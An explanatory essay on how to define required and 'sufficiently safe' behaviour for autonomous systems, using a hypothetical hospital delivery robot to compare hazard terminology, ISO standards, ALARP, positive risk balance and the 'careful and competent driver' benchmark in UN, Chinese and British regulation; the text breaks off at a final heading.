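# Defining Required Behaviour for Autonomous Systems: What "Sufficiently Safe Throughout Its Life" Means

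## What required behaviour means, and the terms used to define it

An autonomous system is a machine that takes decisions in the world without direct human control. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery drones and many of the newer robots in warehouses and hospitals. The system's required behaviour is what it must do, and what it must never do, to be safe enough. An engineer has to write this down, and often a regulator has to accept it, before anyone puts the machine to work near people. Engineers have long done the same for aircraft and factory machinery, but there they could usually count on a trained person to deal with whatever the designers had not thought of. Without that person, as *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) points out, developers have to argue that the system will meet safety standards by itself, under all anticipated conditions, for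 as long as it operates.

*Body of Knowledge definitions*, a glossary from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP) at the University of York, uses a kettle that switches itself off as an example of a machine that is automatic but not autonomous. Under its definition, an autonomous system makes decisions that a person might otherwise have made and that need some understanding of the situation, such as whether an object is a person or a lamp-post. The distinction is not sharp, and it matters mostly because an open environment and a very large range of options make it hard to list in advance what the machine should do.

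A hypothetical but ordinary hospital delivery robot is a wheeled cabinet, about waist high, that carries medicines, meals and linen from the stores to the wards unaccompanied. It shares the corridors with hurrying nurses, distracted visitors, patients on crutches or pushing drip stands, and occasionally a team running with a bed. It senses its surroundings with a laser scanner and cameras. It moves at walking pace, which is fast enough with a full load to break an old person's hip. The hospital expects to keep it for ten years, during which the brakes will wear, the manufacturer will send software updates, and the hospital will turn a storeroom on its route into a children's clinic.

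The York programme set out its objectives for this kind of problem in 2018 and 2019, and AAIP (2020) announced the first free practical guidance in an online collection, the Body of Knowledge. Defining required behaviour is the first of the collection's four areas. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Defining required behaviour* states the objective as "Define how the RAS must behave in order to be sufficiently safe", where RAS means a robotic and autonomous system. The objective has four tasks: identifying hazards, identifying the system behaviour that leads to them, defining safety requirements, and working out how security affects safety.

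According to the York account, safety assurance has to demonstrate that a system's behaviour is sufficiently safe throughout its life, and the first stage of that work is defining sufficiently safe behaviour. The definition therefore has to hold for the system's whole life. One that fits the hospital only as it was on opening day can't be used to show that the system is sufficiently safe in year seven. Machines that learn in operation make this harder, because their behaviour can still change after the designers finish. AAIP defines reinforcement learning, one common technique, as letting computers "determine their required behaviour through exploration". *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) also lists adaptation after deployment among the reasons to treat reliability as a task for the whole lifecycle, from the first requirements to later changes.

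### Hazard, risk and the other safety terms

Safety engineers give ordinary words narrow meanings, which vary slightly between documents. One blind corner in the hospital can illustrate most of these terms.

A hazard is a condition of the system that can develop into an accident, and under AAIP's definition a sequence of normal events is enough to cause that development. If the robot approaches the corner too fast to stop within the stretch of floor it can see, that is a hazard, even on the many trips when nobody is coming the other way. If a patient steps out and the robot hits them, the collision is the accident and the patient's broken hip is the harm.

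What counts as harm depends on the standard. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares three sets of definitions. In ISO 26262, the main standard on faults in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, harm means physical injury or damage to people. UL 4600, a standard specific to autonomous vehicles, instead uses "loss", which also includes injury to animals and damage to property or the environment. Even the narrower definition covers more than collisions. Emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the count later rose to 74. Often the car had made no dangerous movement, and might simply have stopped to avoid a crash in a situation it couldn't handle. Nobody has definitively shown that these cases injured anyone, but delaying a fire crew puts people at risk, as does a delivery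 robot that stops across a corridor in front of a resuscitation team.

Risk combines the likelihood and severity of a harm. AAIP defines it as severity times probability, while the vehicle standards call it a "combination" and leave the arithmetic open. The choice matters because multiplication can give very different harms the same risk. If a bruise has a severity of 1 and a broken hip a severity of 100, a bruise on one trip in a hundred and a broken hip on one trip in ten thousand both score 0.01, though a hospital might reasonably refuse to treat them as equal. The inputs are also imprecise. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, describes risk as partly a social construct, shaped by things that are hard to quantify, such as how people will really use the machine. Habli defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, which leaves open who decides what is acceptable and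 by what criteria.

A safety requirement states something the system or one of its parts must achieve in operation, precisely enough for someone to check it. For the corner, it could state that the robot shall never travel too fast to stop within the stretch of floor its sensors can detect. Verification means checking whether the robot meets this requirement, and an engineer can do much of this with a tape measure and a loaded cabinet. Validation means checking whether the requirement is the right one. It might not be if, for example, a patient is lying on the floor below the scanner's beam and the robot detects a clear corridor. Definitions of validation vary too. In ISO 21448, a second vehicle standard, it means gaining enough confidence, from examination and tests, that the system will meet its criteria for acceptable risk.

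A safety case is usually defined as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Koopman and Widen trace this definition to a British defence standard. The robot's safety case would include the claim, among many others, that collisions at corners are sufficiently unlikely, supported by stopping tests, a survey of the corridors and a maintenance schedule for the brakes. A safety case is specific to its environment. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, give the example of a humanoid robot that is physically the same in a factory and in a retirement home. The hazards and the measures against them differ between the two places, so a safety case written for the factory would not apply to the retirement home.

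### Sense, understand, decide, act

McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous system as repeating a four-step cycle. First, it senses its environment and produces readings, such as a barometer's measurement of air pressure. Next, it "understands", which here means computing something more abstract from those readings, such as altitude from air pressure, corrected for temperature and weather. The readings and the derived properties together make up the system's world model. The system uses that model to decide on a course of action, and then it acts. The action changes the surroundings and the system's own state, the sensors detect the change, and the cycle starts again.

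McDermid and colleagues define behaviour as the externally observable part of what a system does, a sequence of states and actions. In the hospital, the robot's scanner returns distance measurements, and software groups some of them into a person with a drip stand, moving left at half a metre per second. The planner issues a command to slow down and keep right, and the motors carry it out. The person can see only this last step, which is the behaviour that people near the robot need protection from.

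The cycle helps engineers locate a mistake. The York group uses one analysis to look for errors in the world model that could lead to a hazardous decision, and a separate one to look for decisions that would be undesirable even with a perfect world model. The world model was wrong if the robot drives into a glass door because the laser passed through the glass. If the robot detects the patient correctly but passes with only two centimetres to spare, the mistake was in the decision, so a better camera would not help.

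### Intended, specified, implemented and actual behaviour

When people say that a robot "did what it was supposed to do", they may be comparing its conduct with any of several things.

Intended behaviour is what people want from the machine. Most of it is unwritten, and people disagree about it. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte et al., 2024) gives the example of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Its passengers might expect it to stop only if a collision is imminent, while the pedestrians might expect it to slow down early and respect their right of way. Somebody has to resolve the conflict, and the decision becomes part of the specified behaviour, a consistent set of requirements for what the vehicle may do under stated conditions. Implemented behaviour is what the hardware and software, as built, will do with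 given inputs. Actual behaviour is what the machine does in operation, under particular physical conditions such as the state of its wheels and the floor.

Suppose the hospital wants its robot to keep out of the way of staff in an emergency. The specification requires the robot to stop whenever a person comes within one metre, and the programmers write code that does so. One night a team comes round the corner with a bed, the robot stops in the middle of the corridor, and the team has to drag the bed around it. The code and the robot's actual behaviour both matched the specification, but the specification didn't capture what the hospital wanted. On another night the floor is wet, and the robot keeps sliding after the code commands a stop at one metre. Here the implemented behaviour is correct but the actual behaviour is not. Verification can detect this second failure if someone thinks to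 test on a wet floor, but only validation can detect the first, because the robot did what was specified.

Poddey, Brade and colleagues explain why the first kind of gap keeps appearing in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019). A purpose such as "drive safely in town" rests on expectations that nobody can state completely, so every written version depends on assumptions, some of which will turn out to be false. A system can therefore operate as specified, pass its verification and still fail its purpose. They also distinguish the behaviour developers expect of a finished system from its actual behaviour, which emerges from interactions among many components. Burton, Habli, Lawton and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the absence of the conditions needed to write a complete specification.

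Developers sometimes deliberately specify behaviour that differs from what the public expects. Koopman and Widen cite the US recall of a driving automation system in which no component had malfunctioned. Its makers had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, in violation of traffic laws.

In the vehicle standards, "intended functionality" means *specified* functionality, so a reader who takes "safety of the intended functionality" to be about what people wanted will misread much of the literature. ISO (2022) notes that the intended behaviour, as the developer specified it, might not match what the driver expects. Poddey and colleagues avoid this confusion by using "aimed" for what people meant and "intended" for what they stated. The everyday sense of "intended" is still clearer for describing a gap between what people meant and what they wrote down.

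### Failures and insufficiencies

The robot that blocked the bed had no broken parts. For most of their history, safety standards concentrated on broken parts, including software defects. The road-vehicle industry now has one standard for such faults and another for everything that goes wrong while all the parts work.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, meaning that an item fails or departs from its design intent. Some failures are random, as when a light detector loses sensitivity with age, and others are systematic, as when firmware crashes. The standard assumes that the function is safe when it works as designed. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), does not make that assumption. BSI, the British standards body, lists it as current but under review. It deals with functional insufficiencies, which ISO divides into two types.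 An insufficiency of specification is a gap or flaw in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a limit of the technology, such as the range of a sensor.

An insufficiency can have no effect for years until a triggering condition, some particular feature of a situation, turns it into hazardous behaviour. ISO's example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. Koopman and Widen describe a similar real case, in which a robotaxi was following an articulated bus. The car's sensors detected both halves of the bus, but its tracking system followed the front half and ignored the back half, and the car hit the back of the bus.

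The two standards therefore define a hazard differently. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) starts from the general definition, "potential source of harm", which ISO 26262 shares with the cross-industry guide ISO/IEC Guide 51. ISO 26262 narrows this to harm from malfunctioning behaviour. ISO 21448 replaces malfunctioning behaviour with "hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level", so a car with no fault can still be a source of harm.

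*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts the faults of outward-looking sensors between the two standards and finds that some straddle them. A cracked lens is a hardware failure and condensation is an environmental influence, but the crack may let the moisture in. A sensor that drifts out of calibration as it ages can fall under either standard, depending on how the analyst frames it. ISO concedes that one could read functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but defends treating them separately on the ground that they need different remedies. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that developers must keep two sets of activities and documents consistent, and that neither set covers how to validate an ISO 26262 safety concept when the sensors are noisy.

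The objection is reasonable as a complaint about paperwork, but the distinction still seems worth keeping because people can use it to find the right remedy. If a brake is worn, a technician can replace it. The robot that stopped in front of the bed has no fault to repair, so someone has to change the rule or keep the robot out of that corridor. Both standards apply only to road vehicles, but the reasoning isn't specific to them.

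### The claim at the top of a safety case

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) is York's current guidance on the whole problem. Version 1.1 appeared in July 2026 and mainly revises the verification stage. SACE provides a process and a set of reusable argument patterns for building a safety case. The top claim, G0, is that the autonomous system is "sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life".

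Everything else in the pattern supports G0. The argument makes separate claims about operation inside and outside the defined operating context, because a system may leave the conditions its designers planned for. Inside the context, developers must show that they have sufficiently mitigated every hazardous scenario. They do this through a safe operating concept, the top-level description of how the system is meant to stay safe, from which they derive the detailed requirements.

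The SACE guidance leaves out two things that G0 depends on. The first is a definition of "sufficiently safe". Hawkins and colleagues call defining it extremely challenging, because it involves risk perception, trade-offs and ethics, and they assume that an acceptable definition already exists. The second is safety work after deployment. Developers should consider operation and maintenance in advance, but SACE does not cover the safety activities carried out during those stages, which are part of what it calls operational safety management.

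Both limits are reasonable for a document about development, and Hawkins and colleagues state them openly, but they leave G0 covering much more than the activities beneath it. If a hospital's supplier had followed every step, the hospital would have a safety argument about the next ten years on the robot's first morning. The standard of safety in that argument would come from elsewhere, and the hospital would still need a separate plan for checking the brakes, the updates and the new children's clinic.

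## What "sufficiently safe" can mean

York's guidance needs a definition of "sufficiently safe" from elsewhere. Five general criteria could supply it, most of them older than driverless cars. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists four: risk as low as reasonably practicable, the French "globally at least as good" rule, minimum endogenous mortality, and positive risk balance. The fifth is absence of unreasonable risk, which is how the vehicle standards define safety.

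The five can lead to different conclusions about the same machine. In an invented example, the managers of the hospital from the previous section want delivery robots to replace the porters who have always moved goods by pushing trolleys. The hospital has 500 beds, always full, and a typical patient stays five days. The injury figures are also invented.

| Injuries per year (invented) | Porters | Robots |
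|---|---|---|
| Staff | 36 | 12 |
| Patients | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 40 | 20 |

The robots halve the total number of injuries but double the number to patients. Suppose also that one patient injury in a hundred is fatal, since a broken hip can kill a frail person, and that injured staff always survive. Koopman and Widen give a starker version of the problem, in which road deaths fall by half while pedestrian deaths double.

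### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Risk specialists say "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the law, treats the two phrases as equivalent. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes its definition from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 mining case. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a safety measure only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. An employer could therefore refuse to spend £1m to spare five workers bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

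This differs from an ordinary cost-benefit test, because a measure can cost more than it is worth and still be compulsory. How much more is a matter of judgement. HSE has no formula, but its guidance includes a rule of thumb from a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Under that rule, a measure may be required even if it costs up to three times its benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public. HSE ignores the firm's size and finances, so an employer can't refuse a measure because it can't afford it. The trade magazine SHP reports that Lord Mance objected to the test when giving the lead judgment in a later appeal, *Baker*.

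HSE also has a rule for measures that move risk from one group to another. If the hazard stays the same, the added risk counts against the benefit. A nurse and a patient in the path of the same moving cabinet face the same hazard, so the four extra patient injuries are subtracted from the 24 staff injuries avoided, and the robots still prevent a net 20 injuries a year. Patients tripping over parked robots would be a new hazard, which the hospital would have to reduce separately, and it would have to give up the robots if the new risk, once controlled, still exceeded the old one.

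The hospital must then look for further measures. Suppose a second scanner near floor level, fitted to every robot, would cost £600,000 over ten years and prevent four patient injuries a year. If the hospital values preventing each injury at £10,000, the benefit over ten years is £400,000. Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the hospital would not buy the scanner. Under ALARP, the cost is only one and a half times the benefit, which is below the lowest of the rule-of-thumb factors, so the hospital must fit the scanner for the robots to be acceptable.

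### Comparisons with what went before

French railway engineers have long used the rule *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), which means "globally at least as good". *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes it as requiring a new system to exceed the safety and performance of existing ones, although the French phrase means that equalling them is enough. "Globally" means taken as a whole, so a gain in one place can make up for a loss in another. The robots meet this rule, with 20 injuries against 40.

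Positive risk balance means that the autonomous system causes less harm than human operation would. A German government ethics commission proposed it for automated driving in 2017, and the German car industry has since treated it as the main test of acceptable safety, according to Koopman and Widen (2024) in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. When the hospital first introduces robots, this rule and the French one give the same result, because the existing system is human porters. The results can differ when the hospital later replaces those robots. A cheaper model that injures 30 people a year would still cause less harm than the porters, and so have a positive risk balance, but it would fail the French rule because the current robots injure only 20.

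Whether the robots have a positive risk balance depends on which harms the hospital counts. They have one for injuries but not for deaths, because expected deaths rise from 0.04 a year to 0.08. The managers could combine staff and patient injuries by counting a staff injury as 1 and a patient injury as some larger number *w*. The porters' total is then 36 + 4*w* and the robots' is 12 + 8*w*, so the robots' total is lower only if *w* is less than 6.

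### Minimum endogenous mortality

This criterion also comes from the railways, but its baseline is the lowest background death rate of any age group rather than the safety of an older system. That group is children between about 5 and 15 in rich countries, whose death rate is given in the railway standard EN 50126 as 2 per 10,000 people a year. A new system must not add significantly to this rate. In practice, engineers allow one twentieth of it, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year.

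With robots, the hospital expects 0.08 patient deaths a year. About 36,500 patients pass through each year, so the risk to each is roughly 0.2 per 100,000, well within the limit. But most stay only five days. For someone who stays all year, for example on a long-term rehabilitation ward, the expected deaths should be divided by the 500 occupied beds instead, which gives a risk of 16 per 100,000, sixteen times the limit. HSE's guidance on assessing risk favours this kind of calculation, which uses a hypothetical person with a fixed pattern of exposure, such as a child who is always at home in the house nearest to a major hazard. With porters, the same calculation gives a risk of eight times the limit, so both the new system and the old one can fail the criterion.

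### Absence of unreasonable risk

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that people judge unacceptable in a given context "according to valid societal moral concepts". This definition is hard to fault, but the hospital's managers can't apply it without finding out what society thinks about injuring patients to spare staff.

Regulators have defined "sufficiently safe" more precisely in different ways. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) compares the main European texts. United Nations Regulation 157 and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 both treat risk as unreasonable if its overall level is higher than for a manual vehicle driven competently and carefully. By analogy, the robots would pass, provided that competent, careful porters caused the 40 injuries. If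 porters who were drunk or looking at their phones caused half of them, the robots would no longer be safer than the competent, careful porters.

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mostly applies the idea after vehicles are on the road, by requiring recalls for specific defects. The relevant factors include how useful the product is, how severe and likely the harm is, and how feasible it is to remove the harm. An investigator working this way would ask why the robots keep hitting patients. If the scanner can't see people who have fallen, that is a defect to fix, whatever has happened to the total.

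The American approach also has the opposite weakness. Koopman points out in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* that the most dangerous car on the market counts as safe enough if nobody can trace its crashes to a particular fault. He imagines a city where every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. The cars would have no defect to recall, but the roads could be much more dangerous than they are now.

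### The case for positive risk balance, and the objections

Positive risk balance has dominated the public argument about driverless cars. Set out in steps, the case for it runs roughly as follows:

1. Human driving does a great deal of harm, including about 40,000 deaths a year on US roads.
2. A driverless fleet would do less harm than people driving in comparable conditions.
3. Developers can show this with enough confidence to act on it.
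4. If total harm falls, the fleet is safe enough to deploy.

The German commission's rule is weaker than this. The commission says licensing "is not justifiable unless" an automated system can be expected to cause less harm than human driving, which makes a positive balance necessary without making it sufficient. There is some basis for the stronger reading, because the commission added that technologically unavoidable risks can be acceptable once the balance is positive. Koopman and Widen accept that a positive balance is necessary but deny that it is sufficient.

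They also doubt that developers can easily show one. A new robotaxi on clear city streets is a poor match for the average American vehicle, which is about 12 years old and sometimes has a drunk driver or travels on snow-covered back roads. Road type alone changes the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania by a factor of about five. Koopman and Widen also describe a "risk subsidy", where other equipment hides the harm done by the automation. They cite an analysis by Noah Goodall in which early users of one driver-assistance feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than with it off, although their cars still did much better than the national fleet, which had fewer safety features. The hospital could make the same mistake if its robots have soft bumpers and its trolleys don't. The fair comparison is with porters pushing trolleys that also have soft bumpers.

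Some of these problems can be fixed. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work at the robotaxi company Waymo, agree that public crash reports lack the mileage figures needed for a fair comparison, and are working on better data and methods. Koopman grants that the industry has made progress in balancing its comparisons, but it has not yet driven enough miles to establish the rate of deaths. The intergovernmental International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulators demand a larger safety margin over human drivers when the baseline is uncertain. A large enough margin would make most of the disputes about road type and vehicle age irrelevant, but it could also keep out systems that are somewhat safer than people.

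The objection about shifted risk would remain even with perfect data. The average risk can fall while one group faces more risk, as the hospital's patients do. In Koopman's most extreme example, US road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but every remaining victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Koopman expects, probably correctly, that the public would reject that outcome. An expert group advising the European Commission went further in 2020 and recommended that no category of road user should end up at greater risk than before.

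If the hospital follows such a rule and refuses the robots because of the four extra patient injuries, it accepts 24 more injuries to staff. Koopman acknowledges this trade-off, and would start with systems that save somewhat fewer lives but meet the other conditions. The rule also needs a list of categories of people. The European group named pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and vehicle passengers, but with finer divisions almost any new system will leave some group worse off. ITF gives the example of careful drivers who become passengers in cars that drive less well than they did. The objection to shifting risk seems strongest when the shifted risk is cheap to remove, as it is with the floor-level scanner. If no such scanner were available, the hospital would have to choose between fewer injuries to staff and fewer injuries to patients.

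The objection about negligence concerns single acts. A driver with a perfect forty-year record who runs a red light while drunk and causes a crash is still guilty, and Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want computer drivers held to the same standard, with the manufacturer responsible. One could reply that courts decide liability after a crash, while a licence concerns risk beforehand, so a company could pay for each negligent crash and still run a fleet that saves lives. That reply is reasonable for rare lapses, and Koopman and Widen ask for "vanishingly small" amounts of negligent driving rather than none. It is weaker for a fleet programmed to roll through stop signs, because the company chose that conduct in advance and put it in every car.

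### The cost of waiting

The best-known reply to all this is that delaying deployment also leads to deaths. Koopman and Widen trace the popular version to *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Groves, which they summarise as arguing that any measurable drop in deaths is a reason to deploy sooner. The report popularised a threshold of 10% better than human drivers. If a fleet that safe replaced all human driving in the United States, it would save about 4,000 lives a year, so holding it back for five years in the hope of something better would mean 20,000 more deaths. The actual number would be lower at first, because no fleet can replace every car at once.

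Some people would go further and accept more deaths in the early years if that brought a much safer technology sooner. This asks people on the road today to take extra risk for a benefit that would go to others later and may never arrive. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after far less driving than human drivers average per death. ITF also cautions that driverless cars may be only the tenth or fiftieth best way to make roads safer, behind measures such as lower speeds. That matters if the measures compete for the same money or political attention. If they don't, a city can lower its speed limits and license robotaxis in the same year.

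Koopman doesn't want to wait for perfection either, and sees no reason for delay once a system meets every condition that matters to the people it affects. So the disagreement is mostly about what should count as a condition, and one can estimate the harm from delay case by case. Keeping the porters for six more weeks while engineers fit the floor-level scanner would lead to two or three extra injuries. The scanner would then prevent four a year, so it would take about seven months to prevent as many injuries as the delay caused. If fitting it took five years, the delay would cause 100 injuries, and the managers should probably start without it.

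### Who sets the threshold

An engineer can calculate that the hospital's decision depends on whether a patient injury counts for more than six staff injuries, but engineering can't settle whether it does. Hawkins and colleagues also warn that people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system than from an equivalent ordinary one, so a direct comparison may be a poor guide. Koopman and Widen cite a study by Liu and colleagues in which people might tolerate a driverless car four or five times as safe as a human driver, but broad acceptance would require a hundredfold improvement. The pattern of harm also matters. HSE observes that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. This aversion is relevant to any fleet whose vehicles share the same software, because one bad update could cause many crashes at once.

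Legislators and regulators set the legal threshold, sometimes inconsistently. Nolte and colleagues found that one German rule requires automated vehicles to be about as safe as ordinary local traffic, while another requires them to be safer. Under a third, a vehicle loses its permit if danger to life and limb "cannot be ruled out", which read literally would keep every vehicle off the road. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves a minister to write the safety principles, which must require at least the safety of a careful and competent human driver. The US government does not approve automated vehicles before sale, but California licenses driverless services. On 21 November 2025, its Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger operating area and a wider range of operating conditions for Waymo. Waymo then asked the state's utilities commission to approve an updated passenger safety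 plan.

Developers must decide much of the detail themselves. UL 4600 even makes whoever writes the safety case responsible for defining "safe". Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how a company should show that it is ready. It introduces *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the twelve criteria Waymo uses before a release. One compares predicted collisions per million miles, at each level of severity, with a human benchmark. Others cover obedience to traffic rules, conduct near pedestrians and cyclists, cybersecurity, and how often cars stop where they shouldn't. Several concern process, such as whether engineers have finished their safety analyses.

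A named owner reports on each method, a steering committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. It can also approve a release with limits, by capping the fleet's mileage, excluding dense fog, or introducing the software gradually. Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, but the paper doesn't publish them. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators will have to agree on minimum benchmarks, and that they first need to agree on what to measure.

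Favarò and colleagues argue that developers need not choose between good averages and good conduct in single events, because Waymo checks both. That meets much of what Koopman and Widen ask for, but the two approaches still differ in how they combine the results. At Waymo no criterion outranks the rest and none is a formal gate, although a single event has sometimes blocked a release. Koopman treats each condition as a minimum, so a system that fails one is unacceptable however well it does on the others. The hospital's robots would do well on total collisions and badly on collisions with vulnerable people. A board using Waymo's method would weigh the two results, while a board using Koopman's would keep the robots out of service until they put patients at no greater risk than the porters did.

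## The careful and competent human as the standard

Road regulators have largely defined a driverless vehicle as safe enough if it is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, meaning one who has the ability to drive well and uses it. The United Nations, China and Britain all published rules or drafts in 2026 based on some version of this standard.

The careful and competent driver is safer than the average driver. As the British government explains in its consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), the average includes skilled drivers who don't always take care, and drivers who are distracted, drunk or otherwise impaired. Suppose, for illustration, that people drive 10% of their miles carelessly and that half of all crashes happen on those miles. If the whole population has 100 crashes over a given distance, careful drivers would have about 56 over the same distance.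 A machine that had 80 would be safer than the average driver but would still fail the standard.

The difference between the two drivers depends on how much harm carelessness causes, which is hard to measure. The consultation paper cites human error as a factor in 88% of recorded collisions in Britain in 2020, but careful drivers make errors too, so the figure doesn't isolate carelessness.

### The UN and Chinese rules

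On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulation adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving systems, or ADS. There are two because countries belong to different treaties. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that UN Regulation No. 185 will be binding in places such as the European Union and Japan, where an authority must approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a treaty whose members include the United States, Canada and China, and each member decides whether to write it into national law.

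The global regulation passed with support from twelve parties, including the United States, China, the EU and Russia, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, member governments have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth do.

The draft that went to the vote required, "as a general concept", that the system match or exceed the safety of "a competent and careful human driver". The adopted rules keep that benchmark and also require the manufacturer to show, in a safety case, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They don't set fixed performance figures, so each manufacturer has to work out what the benchmark means for its own vehicle and persuade an authority that it has done so properly.

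A separate guidance document is meant to help with that. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises wording proposed in July 2026, which calls the human driver a "technology-neutral comparator". Manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the concept, and how they allow for national differences. They could use a model of a reference driver, a list of behaviours, or both, and the guidance would not presume that any one approach is better. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the whole document is still a draft, and the forum may adopt it in March 2027.

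Because of this flexibility, two manufacturers could both truthfully say they had met the benchmark after measuring themselves against quite different drivers. This inconsistency could also affect other countries, because an approval in one is meant to count in the others.

China has gone further in making the benchmark compulsory. Its first mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. The Standard's *China issues mandatory safety requirements for autonomous vehicles* translates the benchmark as a "qualified and attentive" human driver, while Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) uses "competent and attentive". Attention is narrower than care, since a driver can watch the road closely and still drive too fast, but a translation is weak evidence that the standard intends this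 difference. As in the UN rules, the system must also pose no unreasonable risk to its occupants or other road users. The standard covers vehicles that need a person ready to take over and vehicles that drive themselves within set limits, but not automated parking. Outside testing organisations will check the manufacturers' evidence on closed courses, on public roads and in simulation.

### Britain's draft principles

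Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The second aim resembles a positive risk balance, and a fleet could fail to achieve it even if every car drove to the required standard. If robotaxis mostly replaced bus journeys, for instance, there would be more cars on the road and possibly more injuries.

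The Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies whose review led to the Act, had consulted on three possible standards:

1. the safety of a competent and careful driver;
2. the safety of a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault;
3. better overall safety than the average driver.

The no-fault standard ignores crashes that somebody else causes but an alert driver would still have avoided, so it is less strict than it sounds. Everyone who replied wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that, so the Commissions left the choice to ministers. When an earlier government proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% were against.

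The draft Statement of Safety Principles, published on 17 June 2026, sets the required safety level as "equivalent" to careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. According to *Automated vehicles*, nobody has defined a higher standard. When the government asked people to describe driving that was better than careful and competent, many repeated the behaviours they had already listed. The government also expects that demands beyond the UN rules would delay deployment and any resulting reduction in deaths. However, the consultancy DG Cities found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. In government-commissioned workshops, people accepted "careful and competent" more readily once they understood that it meant better than average, but they often found the phrase ambiguous.

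The draft spells out the standard in ten principles. Seven are expected of any good driver: obey traffic law and the Highway Code, keep control of the vehicle, anticipate and respond to hazards, adapt to the road and the weather, behave predictably, take care around other road users (especially vulnerable ones), and respond safely to the emergency services. The other three concern the machine or the fleet: vehicles should improve road safety for everyone, operate only within their design limits, and suit the territory where they will drive.

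The principle about improving safety for everyone is weaker than the government's explanation of it. According to the explanation, overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group of road users. The principle rules out only a "disproportionate increase in risk to any group", which implies that some increase could be proportionate. The hospital robots in the previous section, which spare 24 members of staff from injury each year but injure four more patients, would conflict with the explanation but might still satisfy the principle.

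### Why there is no number

Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government refused, mainly because it could not gather the evidence in time. Britain has no large fleet of self-driving vehicles, and trials are too small and too local to give statistically significant results. The comparison would also be difficult because safety varies between types of road and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Collision figures are also only available after the event, so a minister deciding whether to authorise a new vehicle would not have them.

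Britain has about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles. A fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without killing anyone to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was lower. No developer can collect that evidence on British roads before it has permission to operate there.

These are good reasons not to make a number the condition for authorisation, but weaker reasons to have no number at all. Ministers must report every year on whether both aims are being met, and "safer than the roads would otherwise be" is a statistical claim. Somebody will have to choose a benchmark for those reports, preferably before the results come in.

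The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government does not appear to have published its response yet. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, Lightwood (2026) told Parliament that the final statement would come before it for approval in 2027. ITS UK, an industry association for transport technology, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but wants clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence.

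### A reference driver

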